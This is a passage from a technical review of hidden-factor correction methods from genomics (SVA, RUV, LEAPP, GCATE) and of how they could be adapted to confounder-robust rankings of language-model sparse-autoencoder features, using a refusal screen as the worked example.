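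The same paper includes simulations built from real gene measurements. The researchers split the samples into two groups at random, then lowered the counts of chosen genes in one group to create true effects of known size. The simulated data keep the hidden factors of the real data, but these factors are not confounders because the groups were random. With 1,000 genes and 6 to 40 samples, MOUTHWASH and a close variant had the best AUC in almost every setting. SVA did better only in small samples where half the genes had true effects. Methods that use negative controls did poorly with ten controls, even though every control truly had no effect, and became competitive with 100.

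### Weak factors and partial repair

A correction can also find the right factor and remove too little of its influence. Errors in the estimated loadings scatter the points sideways on the plot of marginal effects against loadings, which flattens the fitted line and makes the estimate of α too small. McKennan and Nicolae (2018), in *Accounting for unobserved covariates with varying degrees of estimability*, calculate the size of this effect when a researcher fits the line by least squares and no gene has a direct effect. For one factor,

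α̂ ≈ α · λ/(λ + σ²),

where σ² is the average noise variance and λ is the number of samples times the average squared loading over all genes.

Suppose a study has 100 samples and noise of variance 1, and the factor has a loading of 0.5 on 5% of the genes and none on the rest. Then λ = 100 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 1.25, and the estimated slope is only 56% of the true one. In the five-feature example, this would replace the true slope of 0.75 with 0.42:

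| Feature | No correction | Slope 0.42 | Slope 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0 |
| D | 0.225 | 0.10 | 0 |

A now ranks first and B has moved above D, but C, which has no direct effect, still ranks above B. With 1,000 samples, λ would be 12.5 and the slope would reach 93% of its true value. Measuring more genes of the same kind would not help, because the average squared loading would stay the same.

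Earlier theory, including that of Wang and colleagues, assumed factors strong enough to make this shrinkage negligible. McKennan and Nicolae think factors are rarely that strong in practice, and that this is one reason corrected test statistics often remain too large. *Controlling bias and inflation in epigenome- and transcriptome-wide association studies* reports an example in data from 500 people. Six correction methods all reduced the distortion in tests for association with age, but none removed it entirely.

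McKennan and Nicolae propose an estimator that undoes the shrinkage, and prove that with enough data it is as accurate as a regression on the recorded factors. They applied it to a study of asthma and DNA methylation, the chemical marks on DNA that help control gene activity. Earlier methods had underestimated the correlation between asthma and the mix of cell types in the samples. The new estimate attributed most of the variation in methylation due to asthma to differences in that mix. If asthma changes which cells are present, then the mix is a consequence of the disease and not a confounder. The corrected ranking would then show which sites asthma affects within a given mix of cells, but leave out the effects it has by changing the mix.

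### Corrections that add false hits

Adjusting for principal components can create false associations, as Dahl, Guillemot and colleagues (2017) explain in *Adjusting for principal components of molecular phenotypes induces replicating false positives*. Suppose a treatment raises the expression of only one gene, q. The first principal component is a weighted sum of all the genes, including q, so the treatment also shifts the component a little. A regression that includes the component compares treated and untreated samples with the same value of it. Because q is higher in the treated samples, the other genes must be slightly lower on average for the sum to be the same (if their weights have the same sign as q's). The treatment then appears to lower genes that it doesn't affect.

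For a treatment effect of size a on gene q, the bias in the estimate for an unrelated gene p is approximately

−a · v_p · v_q,

where v_p and v_q are the two genes' weights in the component. With 13,120 genes, as in the data that Dahl and colleagues used, a typical weight is about 0.009 and the bias is less than a ten-thousandth of a. It becomes serious when the treatment affects many genes, because their contributions can add up.

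Dahl and colleagues took real gene measurements from 375 people and added a simulated genetic variant that explained 30% of the variation in each of 5% of the genes. Correcting with principal components of the raw data greatly inflated the false positive rate and made the true effects harder to detect. Correcting with components of the residuals also inflated the false positive rate dramatically. SVA, which uses the label when it estimates the factors, kept the rate roughly correct.

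These false hits can survive replication because the bias depends on the genes' weights, which are likely to be similar in another data set with the same kinds of hidden factors. If they are, a second study will find the same wrong genes with the same signs. A larger study makes them more significant. Dahl and colleagues also warn against choosing the number of components that yields the most hits, a common practice in genetics, because extra components can add false hits.

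SVA's good result came from a variant independent of the hidden factors. In the published version (Dahl, Guillemot and colleagues, 2019), a squared correlation of about 10% between label and confounder was enough to raise the false-positive rate more than tenfold for all the standard two-step methods, which first estimate the factors and then adjust for them. That is a correlation of about 0.32, lower than any at which Sun and colleagues found SVA far behind LEAPP. But the two results are for different measures, and a method can rank genes fairly well while declaring far too many of them hits.

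A related problem can occur in genome-wide association studies, which test genetic variants for association with a trait. Grinde, Browning and colleagues (2024) show that adjusting for principal components of the genetic data can induce collider bias in these studies (*Adjusting for principal components can induce collider bias in genome-wide association studies*).

*Combining location-and-scale batch effect adjustment with data cleaning by latent factor adjustment* describes a further weakness of SVA in small data sets. The 2008 version gives a low weight to some genes that differ between the two classes only by chance. The correction changes these genes less than others, so it tends to preserve chance differences near the top of the list.

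True differences can also disappear if the researcher corrects the data for one label and then studies another. Varma, Puebla and Helms (2020), in *Blind estimation and correction of microarray batch effect*, ran SVA on 878 healthy tissue samples without including the subjects' sex as an input. The more surrogate variables they removed, the fewer genes differed between men and women. In colon cancers, SVA eventually removed almost all the differences between two known subtypes. SVA treats an unlisted biological difference as another hidden factor, so each new label needs its own correction.

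### Why principal components do well in genetics

Some of the most favourable results come from studies of a different design, which map expression quantitative trait loci (eQTLs) by testing a very large number of genetic variants for association with gene expression. In liver tissue, *Identification, Replication, and Functional Fine-Mapping of Expression Quantitative Trait Loci* reports 1,787 associations between genes and nearby variants with SVA and 873 without it. The associations found with SVA were also more likely to replicate in other tissue collections.

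In this setting, principal components can beat SVA. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PCA outperforms popular hidden variable inference methods for molecular QTL mapping*, compared them with SVA and two other methods on 362 simulated data sets. They scored each method by the area under its precision–recall curve, which summarises precision over lists of every length. In the more realistic of their two designs, principal components beat the alternatives on 11% to 88% of the data sets, depending on the alternative, and lost on almost none. Principal components took seconds to compute, while SVA took up to a few minutes.

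This doesn't conflict with the results of Dahl and colleagues. Most variants affect only one or a few genes, so the components contain almost none of the signal. Hidden factors are also rarely correlated with a given variant, so they mainly add noise. Neither condition holds when a study tests a single label that may affect many genes, such as whether tissue is diseased or healthy. A feature screen also has a single label, so it is closer to the simulations of Sun and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues than to the eQTL benchmarks.

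### When the order improved and when it got worse

The results depend mainly on how strong the hidden factor is, how strongly it correlates with the label, and how many genes the label affects directly.

| Condition | Effect on the order |
|---|---|
| Factor moves many genes and has little correlation with the label | Improved or became more stable with all the main methods |
| Factor is strongly correlated with the label, and the label affects few genes | Improved most with LEAPP and related methods; SVA gained less and sometimes ranked genes worse than no correction |
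| Factor is too weak to estimate well | Improved only in part, or not at all |
| Negative controls are few or unsuitable | Methods that depend on them fell behind |
| Label affects many genes, and the correction uses components of the raw data | Got worse, as false hits rose and true effects weakened |

None of these studies tested the case in which the direct effects follow the same pattern across genes as the loadings. When a referee asked about this case, Sun and colleagues replied that it might be very difficult for every method, and that identifying the relevant genes becomes impossible if the two patterns match closely enough.

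## How would the correction be run on neuron or feature activations?

No published study appears to have used surrogate-variable analysis, RUV or LEAPP to correct a ranking of a language model's neurons or features. The closest work corrects embeddings (the lists of activations with which a neural network summarises an input) of cell images or brain scans, but doesn't rank individual units. *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (Schuster, 2024) uses sparse autoencoders to interpret models of gene expression, not to correct a screen.

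A researcher therefore has to adapt the gene methods. For example, a screen for refusal might use 4,000 prompts, half of which the model refuses, and a dictionary of 16,384 features.

### One row per prompt

Each row of the activation matrix should be a prompt, not a token. With 64 tokens per prompt, a table of tokens would have 256,000 rows, but the label and the template take only one value per prompt. If each group of m rows shares a label and its values have pairwise correlation ρ, the variance of the estimated effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what the ordinary formula gives. For 64 tokens and a ρ of 0.1, this factor is 7.3, so the ordinary standard error is 2.7 times too small.

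Prompts that share a template cause the same problem. If the 4,000 prompts come from 200 templates with 20 prompts each, and ρ is 0.3, the factor is 6.7. Features that respond to the template have the highest ρ, so their z-scores are the most inflated and they move up the list.

If most templates contain both refused and answered prompts, the researcher can enter the template as a covariate and compare prompts within each template. If each template has only one label, that comparison is impossible, and the researcher has to treat the template as the unit of analysis, either by averaging its prompts into one row or by using cluster-robust standard errors, which allow for correlation among prompts from the same template.

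### One number per feature

The rule that reduces a feature to one number per prompt can itself create a hidden factor. A feature that fires at random on 0.5% of tokens will fire at least once in 27% of 64-token prompts, but in 47% of 128-token prompts. Any rule based on the maximum, or on whether the feature fired at all, will make features correlate with prompt length. The mean over tokens avoids this but dilutes the signal from a feature that fires only once. The simplest remedy is to cut all prompts to the same length. Where that isn't possible, length has to be included in the regression.

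The researcher should drop features that almost never fire. If a feature unrelated to refusal fires on eight of the 4,000 prompts, the chance that all eight have the same label is 0.8%. Among a thousand such features, about eight will look like perfect predictors. Requiring a feature to fire on at least 40 prompts, or 1%, would exclude them. The cut-off is arbitrary, so the researcher should set it without looking at the labels. It will also exclude any rare feature that matters, which is a reason to publish the list of dropped features.

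### Values that are mostly zero

The correction for genes assumes roughly normal noise. A feature that fires on 5% of 4,000 prompts has 3,800 zeros and 200 positive values, which is far from normal. A common fix for skewed data is to replace each value x with log(1 + x) and then divide each feature by its standard deviation. The logarithm shrinks the largest values but leaves the zeros unchanged.

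Another option is to record only whether the feature fired. Carlson does this because the strength of an activation is not yet a well-understood quantity, and *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does it before grouping documents by their features. The linear model then gives way to a logistic one:

log odds that feature j fires on prompt i = cⱼ + Xᵢβⱼ + ZᵢΓⱼ,

where cⱼ sets how often the feature fires in general. Du, Wasserman and Roeder (2023), in *Simultaneous inference for generalized linear models with unmeasured confounders*, developed a correction for models of this kind, called GCATE. It covers yes/no data and counts as well as normal data, and works as follows:

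1. Fit the label's marginal effects and the hidden factors together by maximum likelihood, with the factors forced to be uncorrelated with the label. Keep the loadings.
2. Fit the model again with these loadings. This time, let the factors correlate with the label, penalise the total size of the direct effects, and require the direct effects to be orthogonal to the loadings.
3. Undo the shrinkage that the penalty causes, and calculate p-values.

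The orthogonality requirement in step 2 replaces the choice of a slope. It is a good approximation only if few features have direct effects.

Du and colleagues tested GCATE on simulated counts for 3,000 genes in 100 or 250 samples. The linear method of Wang and colleagues, applied to log-transformed counts, gave too many false positives and exceeded the target of 20% false discoveries. GCATE did about as well as a regression that included the true factors, and had better power and precision than the linear method. The simulation favours GCATE because the counts came from the model it assumes. Du and colleagues also acknowledge that negative controls or an empirical null might have improved the linear method. Their theory requires more features than prompts. The refusal screen meets this condition, but a screen with 40,000 prompts and the same dictionary would not.

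A researcher could also count the tokens on which each feature fires. Features tend to fire in bursts, so a negative binomial model, which allows for extra variation, would suit these counts better than a Poisson model. Nobody has compared the options on activations, so it would be prudent to run both the log-transformed and yes/no versions and see which features rank highly in both.

### Recorded properties go in first

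The researcher should include each prompt's length, language, source and template in the regression before estimating any hidden factors, because these values are known exactly, whereas a surrogate variable contains error. Removing their patterns first also helps the estimated factors capture variation from sources that nobody recorded. Even 15 columns of covariates use up little of the information in 4,000 prompts. The regression should exclude consequences of the behaviour. In a screen for reasoning, for example, the length of the model's answer may be a result of the reasoning.

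Correcting for a recorded factor can leave much of its effect in place. In *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings*, Tao, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied ComBat, a method from genetics that adjusts the mean and spread of each unit for a known batch, to embeddings from BrainLM, a network trained on brain scans. The subjects had been scanned at nine sites. After the correction, a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying the site fell from 94% to 29%, but a nonlinear classifier's fell only from 90% to 64%. Combinations of units still identified the site after ComBat had adjusted each unit separately. This matters less for a screen, which compares the means of single features, than for a classifier built from the top-ranked features.

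Tao and colleagues also tested a design in which each source has only one label. A classifier using embeddings from a second network separated patients from healthy subjects with 61% accuracy when two sites each supplied both groups, and with 100% accuracy when one site supplied all the patients and the other all the healthy subjects. No covariate can correct the second design, because a subject's site fully determines their diagnosis.

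### Are there broad shared factors to find?

Dense activations appear to have the broad shared factors that a surrogate variable needs. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) analysed the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. In six language models, 30 principal components held 40% to 90% of its variance. The analysis pooled all the layers, so some of this variance may come from differences between layers.

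*Learning What to Forget* (2026) gives figures closer to what a correction would use, because it separates toxic texts from safe ones. In a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with 4,096 dimensions, 50 components accounted for 47% of the variance among toxic texts and 40% among safe ones. If the variance were spread evenly, 50 components would account for 1.2%.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses one row of activations per example, taken at the last token. It compares the direction that best separates true from false statements with the strongest direction at right angles to it. The second direction accounted for 9% to 43% of the variance across eight tasks, and more than the truth direction did in six of them.

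However, the largest pattern may be an artefact of a few enormous values. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in Pythia-160M, a small language model, the first component holds about 93% of the variance at layers 3 and 4, but 6% after the model's final normalisation and 4% to 5% in untrained copies. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) finds that one or two components can hold 50% to 90% of the variance in models with some huge activations, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has values around 8,000. Models whose values stay below about 40, such as Llama 3 8B, need hundreds of components to hold that much. These huge values often occur at the first token of a text. A researcher should therefore leave out that token and divide each unit by its standard deviation before looking for shared patterns.

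The measurements also give a reason not to remove the top components of the raw activations. In *Learning What to Forget*, the first 28 components contained 90% of the separation between toxic and safe text, so removing them would remove most of the difference that a researcher screening for toxicity is looking for.

Sparse features have fewer broad factors. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features that fire on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. Some track the position in the text or the part of speech, and others track the first principal component or how uncertain the model is about the next token. These dense features are not an accident of training, because a new autoencoder trained on activations with their directions removed learned almost no features of this kind. But there are few of them. At layer 25, 21 promote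 or suppress words with a particular first letter, and those 21 make up 20% of the dense features, which implies about 105 in all.

Most other features fire together in small groups. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) linked the 1% of feature pairs that share the most information about when they fire, and found 814 clusters of four or more features. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes families in which specific features fire along with a general one but rarely with each other. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) finds that features with similar directions fire together more often than random pairs do.

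The correction can detect a factor shared by a few features and miss a confounder that affects many. For 4,000 prompts and 16,384 features, a factor's squared loadings must add up to about 2.0 for it to be detectable. A family of nine features with loadings of 0.5 passes that threshold at 2.25, while a template that moves 150 features with loadings of 0.1 falls short at 1.5. Yet with a confounding strength of 0.75, the template would shift each of the 150 marginal effects by 0.075, or 4.7 standard errors.

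One way round this is to estimate the factors from the dense activations and use them to correct the features. The hidden factor is a property of the prompt, so the same column of values applies to both the activations and the features. The researcher would apply the SVD to the dense residuals, regress every feature on the label and the resulting patterns to get its loadings, and then estimate α from the features as usual. Since the autoencoder computes its features from the dense activations, any factor that affects the features must also be present in those activations. Nobody has tested whether this works better than using the features alone.

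### How many factors, and what are they?

The permutation test and bi-cross-validation can estimate the number of factors, r, and GCATE has its own criterion, which is the error of the fit plus a penalty for each factor. On sparse features, all of these may give a very large r, because each family of features counts as a pattern. It is safer to repeat the correction with, say, 5, 10, 20 and 40 factors and check whether the top 100 features stop changing.

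The researcher should then find out what the factors stand for by comparing them with properties left out of the regression, such as topic, the share of digits or the number of question marks. The recorded covariates can't be used for this, because the regression has already made the estimated factors uncorrelated with them. The researcher should remove the part of each property that the label predicts, then regress the rest on all the factors together, since each factor may be a mixture. A high R² means that the factors explain most of the remaining variance, so the correction accounts for most of that property.

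The researcher can test the correction on a known factor by leaving the template out of the covariates in a trial run, much as Leek and Storey withheld the type of kidney tissue, and checking how well the estimated factors predict it. If they explain 90% of the variation in template, they will probably also capture unrecorded factors of similar strength, but if they explain only 20%, the correction is unlikely to work. The researcher then puts the template back into the regression for the final run.

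### Choosing negative controls

Correcting for ten hidden factors requires at least ten negative controls. But in the gene simulations, ten controls did poorly and 100 did well, which suggests using 100 or more.

Features for position and punctuation are natural candidates for controls. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found position features by correlating each feature's direction with the distance from the start of the text, the last line break and the last full stop. Features that track the distance from the start are of little use if all prompts have the same length, because their average then barely varies between prompts. Features that track sentences or paragraphs, or that fire on colons and line breaks, vary with layout and could reveal a template, but they probably carry little information about topic. To correct for topic, the researcher would need controls that respond to it, such as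 features for sports or place names, and a good reason to think that the behaviour doesn't affect them.

Whether a control is valid also depends on which tokens the activations come from. If the researcher reads them from the prompt, before the model replies, refusal can't have changed the punctuation. If they come from text the model wrote, reasoning may itself produce short sentences and numbered steps, in which case features for sentence position would have a direct effect.

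Some features that are active everywhere would make poor controls. A pair at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B closely tracks the model's uncertainty about the next token, which may well change when the model is about to refuse. Other features seem to represent different topics in different texts. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the features they studied, and a researcher can't tell whether a feature is a suitable control without knowing what it does.

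Random features don't solve the problem. If 5% of the dictionary has direct effects, a random set of 200 will include about ten features that do, and nobody will know which. Using a random set also adds no information, since it relies on the same assumption as robust regression, which uses all the features. Dead features have no direct effect, but they are zero on every prompt, so they fit any slope, as feature E did in the five-feature example.

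The researcher can partly check the controls by estimating α from half of them and using it to correct the z-scores of the other half. If the corrected z-scores are not centred on zero with a spread of about 1, some controls may have direct effects, or a factor may be missing.

Research on cell images uses control samples instead of control features. Each batch includes wells of cells that received no drug, so any difference between these wells across batches comes from the batch. Tabak, Fan and colleagues (2017), in *Correcting Nuisance Variation using Wasserstein Distance*, learn a transformation for each batch that makes the untreated cells look alike across batches. They argue that methods such as SVA and RUV-2 treat each unit separately, whereas a batch can change correlated units of an embedding together. *Improving Molecular-Morphology Contrastive Pretraining using Deep-Learning-based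 Morphology Profiles* (2026) uses untreated wells to match the correlations between units across batches. It reports that without this correction, embeddings mainly reflect which laboratory they came from.

The equivalent for the refusal screen would be a set of harmless requests written in every template. The researcher would have to know the templates and have enough harmless requests in each. *Progress and new challenges in image-based profiling* (2025) lists the same requirement, reliable and sufficient controls in every batch, as a limitation of a related method.

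Pairs of prompts could give a more precise measurement. In *Signal-Noise Factorization Isolates Nuisance Variation into Removable Subspaces*, Kirti and Zylberberg (2026) passed clean and corrupted versions of the same images through a network and applied an SVD to the differences. In a network with standard training, 11 directions accounted for 90% of the variation caused by 11 types of corruption. Removing such directions improved the classification of corrupted images. Similarly, the difference between the same request in two templates would show how strongly each feature responds to the change of template. This works only for factors the researcher has thought of, and removing a direction can also remove any part of the behaviour that lies along it.

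### Estimating and reporting

With ten hidden factors and 15 columns of recorded covariates, the refusal screen involves these quantities:

| Quantity | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Activation matrix Y | 4,000 × 16,384 | One value per prompt and feature, about 65.5 million in all |
| Behaviour label X | 4,000 × 1 | Refused or answered |
| Recorded covariates | 4,000 × 15 | Length, language, source and template |
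| Hidden factors Z | 4,000 × 10 | Estimated value of each factor on each prompt |
| Loadings Γ | 16,384 × 10 | Response of each feature to each factor |
| Confounding strengths α | 10 × 1 | Shift of each factor with the label |
| Marginal effects τ and direct effects β | 16,384 × 1 each | Scores before and after correction |

Dropping rare features reduces every dimension of 16,384. The calculation takes little compute because the patterns across prompts can be found from a 4,000 × 4,000 table of dot products between rows.

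The researcher should estimate α twice, once from the controls and once by robust regression on all the features. The two methods rest on different assumptions, so if they disagree widely, at least one estimate is wrong. The researcher then subtracts Γα from the marginal effects, divides the resulting z-scores by a robust estimate of their spread, and ranks the features.

The report should print the old and new rankings side by side, with each feature's loadings, the estimates of α and the number of factors. It should also give the overlap at k, the share of the top k features that appear in both lists. Two random lists of 100 from this dictionary would share 0.6 features on average. If 95 of the top 100 features appear in both lists, the correction hardly matters for the features under study. If only 30 do, the choice of method determines most of the list, but the overlap doesn't show which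 list is better.

### Using features to adjust for confounders in text

Zhong, Keith and Field (2026), in *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, work the other way round. They want to estimate the effect of one variable on another when a text influences both. For example, an article's topic may affect both the device on which people read it and how often they share it. Features of the text stand in for the confounder:

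1. Train a small autoencoder, with 128 features, on embeddings of the texts.
2. Select features that predict the treatment (here, the device), starting with none and gradually adding more.
3. Stop when the remaining features no longer improve the prediction on held-out texts.
4. Adjust for the selected features, either by matching treated and untreated texts or with double machine learning, which models both the treatment and the outcome.

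They tested this on 18,331 newsgroup posts with a simulated treatment whose true effect was 2. When the confounder was whether a post was about computers, the unadjusted estimate was off by 0.153 on average. Matching on all 128 features reduced the error to 0.036, and matching on the selected ones reduced it to 0.031. With double machine learning, the error was 0.048 using the features but 0.187 using the original embeddings, worse than with no adjustment.

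Matching gave low errors, but with all the features, only 0.3% of the treated posts had a match. Selecting features raised this to 15%, but the 95% confidence intervals then contained the true effect in only 65% of the simulations, down from 91%. The results were also less clear for 62,007 European Union laws with five overlapping topics. Double machine learning on the features only reduced the error from 0.286 to 0.132, and matching had a lower error but used less than 1% of the treated texts.

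Zhong and colleagues selected between 22 and 109 features in each newsgroup test, which they attribute to many features encoding the same topic. A surrogate variable relies on this kind of redundancy. But their selection step would be dangerous in a feature screen, where the label takes the place of the treatment and the features are also the outcomes. The features that best predict refusal would include those with direct effects, and adjusting for them would remove the effects the screen is meant to find.

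## Which assumptions fail when the hidden factor belongs to the prompt?

The correction suits laboratory batches well because a batch shifts thousands of genes by much the same amount in sick and healthy samples, and nobody thinks the disease causes that shift. It suits properties of prompts less well. Researchers often choose the template together with the behaviour, a cue word may change only a few features, and a model's wording can be a result of the behaviour under study. Leek's thesis, *Surrogate Variable Analysis*, guarantees a corrected ranking only under certain conditions. Prompts can violate such conditions in at least seven ways, and collecting more prompts of the same kind helps with few of them.

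### When the factor nearly coincides with the behaviour

When the hidden factor and the label are highly correlated, few prompts have one without the other. The variance of every corrected effect is multiplied by 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is that correlation. For one hidden factor, this equals the 1 + α² in the earlier formula.

The table applies this to the refusal screen with 4,000 prompts and 16,384 features. Its last column gives how many features the factor must affect, each with a loading of 0.3, before an SVD can detect it. That number rises with ρ because regressing on the label removes the part of the factor that the label predicts, leaving only 1 − ρ² of its variance in the residuals.

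| Correlation ρ | Template's share of refused / answered prompts | Variance grows by | 4,000 prompts are worth | Features needed for detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% / 50% | 1 | 4,000 | 22 |
| 0.6 | 80% / 20% | 1.6 | 2,560 | 35 |
| 0.95 | 97.5% / 2.5% | 10 | 390 | 230 |
| 0.99 | 99.5% / 0.5% | 50 | 80 | 1,130 |
| 1 | 100% / 0% | no estimate | 0 | never detectable |

At 0.99, the comparison depends entirely on ten refused prompts without the template and ten answered prompts with it, so a single odd prompt can move a feature up the list. If the template changes fewer than about 1,100 features, the SVD doesn't detect it and the template features stay at the top.

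When the hidden factor and the variable of interest have a correlation of 1, correction cannot recover the variable's effect. *Randomization in Laboratory Procedure Is Key to Obtaining Reproducible Microarray Results* gives an example in which several laboratories processed the same RNA samples. Two centres washed the male and female samples separately, and two others grouped the samples by strain. At all four, the list of genes for the confounded variable was much longer than at centres without that confounding. Correcting for the batch in such a design would also remove the biological signal. *Risk-conscious correction of batch effects* adds that false hits may dominate the top of the list, because batch differences are typically larger than treatment differences.

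A classifier that only counts how often each word appears can give a quick warning of a confounder in the prompts. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tried one on a set of 400 prompts that several studies of test awareness rely on. It separated the "testing" prompts from the "deployment" prompts with an AUC of 0.993, compared with 0.595 for length alone. A high score doesn't prove confounding, since harmful requests also differ from harmless ones in their words. The words that separate the two groups are more informative than the score. Here they included "choice" and "choices" for one group and "write" and "message" for the other, which suggests that the groups differ in format.

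The remedy is to add prompts with the missing combinations. Adding 200 refused prompts without the template and 200 answered prompts with it lowers the correlation from 0.99 to 0.81 and the variance multiplier from 50 to 2.9. Adding 400 prompts in the old proportions would leave both figures almost unchanged.

### When many features have direct effects

The standard errors from robust regression are reliable only if |β|₁√n/p is close to zero, where |β|₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all direct effects. This condition gets stricter as n grows. Wang and colleagues need only |β|₁/p to be close to zero for the estimate of α itself to approach the true value.

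Suppose 500 of the 16,384 features have a direct effect of 0.3, so that |β|₁ is 150. Then |β|₁√n/p is 0.18 with 400 prompts and 1.8 with 40,000. More prompts make the problem worse because the direct effects can bias the fitted line by an amount that doesn't depend on n, while the standard errors keep shrinking. Here the bias is on the order of 150/16,384, or 0.009. In the five-feature example, the standard error after correction was 0.0625 with 400 prompts, so a bias of 0.009 would be small by comparison. With 40,000 prompts the standard error is 0.00625, and the same bias shifts the z-score of a feature with a loading of 1 by about 1.4.

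That mainly affects the count of hits rather than their ranking, since 0.009 is small beside an effect of 0.3. The ranking becomes less reliable when the behaviour is broad. Reasoning, for example, changes a text's vocabulary, layout and sentence length, so it could easily have direct effects on thousands of features. With 5,000 effects of 0.3, |β|₁/p is 0.09, and the slope itself may be quite inaccurate.

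A researcher can check whether direct effects are rare by re-estimating α after dropping the 5%, 10% and 20% of features farthest from the line. The estimate should settle at once if they are rare, so continued drift suggests that they are not.

Choosing a closer comparison reduces the number of direct effects. Refused requests differ from general web text in nearly every way, but they differ much less from answered requests on the same subjects. A closer comparison also narrows the question, because the screen then finds what distinguishes refusal among similar requests rather than from text in general.

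### When the direct effects follow the loadings

The referee asked Sun and colleagues about direct effects that follow the loadings. They replied that this case might be no harder than a correlation between the factor and the label, or that it might be very difficult for every method. The arithmetic supports the second answer.

Suppose β = 0.5Γ for most features and α = 0.75. The marginal effect of these features is then 0.5Γ + 0.75Γ = 1.25Γ. They all lie on a line with slope 1.25, and robust regression attributes the whole slope to the hidden factor.

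| Feature | Loading Γ | Direct effect β | Marginal effect τ | Corrected with slope 1.25 | Corrected with slope 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True hit | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Unrelated feature | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0 |

The true hit disappears, and a feature with no direct effect shows up as a strong negative hit. More prompts can restore the precision lost to a correlation between factor and label, but in this case they only make the researcher more confident in the wrong slope.

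Geneticists have some reason not to worry about this, because a gene's sensitivity to Monday's reagents has no obvious connection to its role in a disease. Bing and colleagues note that some of the theory rests on a stronger assumption, that the part of the direct effects lying along the loadings vanishes as the number of measurements grows. With prompts, a feature's sensitivity to the hidden factor can be closely connected to its role in the behaviour. If most of the refused requests are about weapons, the features that respond most to the topic may well be the ones that respond most to danger, and so to whatever makes the model refuse.

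Valid negative controls would still give a slope of 0.75 in this example, so the two estimates of α would disagree. Making the factor equally common on both sides is better protection. With α = 0, the marginal effects equal the direct effects, and the plain screen gives 0.4 and 0. Running the robust correction after balancing would undo this benefit, because most features would lie on a line with slope 0.5 and the correction would again reduce the true hit to 0. A balanced factor should enter the regression as a recorded covariate, which keeps it out of the residual patterns.

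### When the factor is narrow or weak

Wang and colleagues assume that each hidden factor is strong, meaning that the sum of its squared loadings grows in proportion to the number of features. In their simulations, each factor's average squared loading was one to nine times the average noise variance, so the factor moved a typical gene at least as much as the noise did. A cue word in a prompt has a much smaller effect on a typical feature.

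If a cue in the refusal screen moves only five features, each with a loading of 0.5, the squared loadings add up to 1.25. This is below the detection limit of about 2.0, so no surrogate variable will represent the cue. With a confounding strength of 0.75, each feature still has a marginal effect of 0.375 and a z-score of about 21. Twenty such cues, each with five features of its own, could fill the top 100. The insertion tests by Ma and colleagues are consistent with this, because they used activating tokens chosen separately for each feature.

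Even if a narrow factor is strong enough to detect, the correction for it may fail. If a cue moves 100 features, the other 16,284 contain no information about α. Wang and colleagues' majority rule then guarantees the correction only if at most 49 features in the whole dictionary have direct effects. With more than that, the direct effects could form a majority among the 100 and set the slope. Wang and colleagues suggest confirmatory factor analysis for factors this narrow, but the researcher must then specify in advance which measurements respond to which factor, and so must already know the cue.

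An undetected factor leaves no sign in the residuals, so the researcher has to test the top features directly, for example by inserting the tokens that activate them most strongly into other texts.

Rewriting the prompts can remove many accidental cues, but not the words that carry the distinction being studied. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of how models represent moral questions framed by rules or by consequences, compared original prompts with versions rewritten to avoid the old wording. Two classifiers based on word statistics scored 1.000 on the original prompts but only 0.500 and 0.438 on the rewritten ones, where guessing gives about 0.5. A hand-made list of keywords still scored 0.750 on the rewritten prompts, because some words in a question have to convey its framing.

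### When the factor acts differently in different contexts

In the equations, a template adds the same amount to a feature whether or not the model refuses. Bing and colleagues allow the hidden factor to depend on the label in any way, including nonlinearly, but they still require its effect on the measurements to be linear. Sparse features violate this linearity assumption at zero, because a template that suppresses a feature changes nothing on prompts where the feature is already inactive.

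The problem is more serious when the template changes the effect of the behaviour. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* trained one set of truth probes on bare statements and another on the same tasks with an instruction to judge correctness. The two sets pointed in largely different directions. The probes trained on bare statements lost accuracy when the instruction was present, and they lost more on factual tasks than on arithmetic.

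Noël measured how much a direction for test awareness depends on the prompt's framing by wrapping the same tasks in six framings that present them as tests and six that suggest ordinary use. Each of the 36 pairs of framings gives a direction. Two directions from the same pair, computed on different tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction. For different pairs, the similarity was 0.37, and only 27% of the variance in direction was common to all pairs. Some disagreement is inevitable because each direction includes the wording of its own framings. But a screen built on one pair would mostly find features specific to that pair.

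For example, suppose a template occurs in 80% of the refused prompts and 20% of the answered ones, and a feature has activation 1 only on refused prompts with the template. Refusal then raises the feature's activation by 1 on prompts with the template and does not change it on the others. A regression that includes the template gives an effect of 0.5, which is wrong for both groups. The feature ranks high, but it would have no effect in a new set of prompts without the template.

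To check whether a feature's effect depends on context, a researcher can split the prompts at the median of each estimated factor and screen the halves separately. The effect depends on context if it is large in one half and absent in the other. If the prompt templates are recorded, the regression can estimate each feature's effect separately for each template, and the researcher can rank features by their average effect or, more cautiously, by their smallest.

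### When the factor is part of the behaviour or results from it

The equation Z = αX + W can mean that the label X and the hidden factor Z are correlated by an accident of sampling, or equally that X causes Z. Bing and colleagues draw an arrow from X to Z in the causal version of their model. The marginal effect τ is then the total effect of the behaviour, and β is only the part that doesn't pass through Z.

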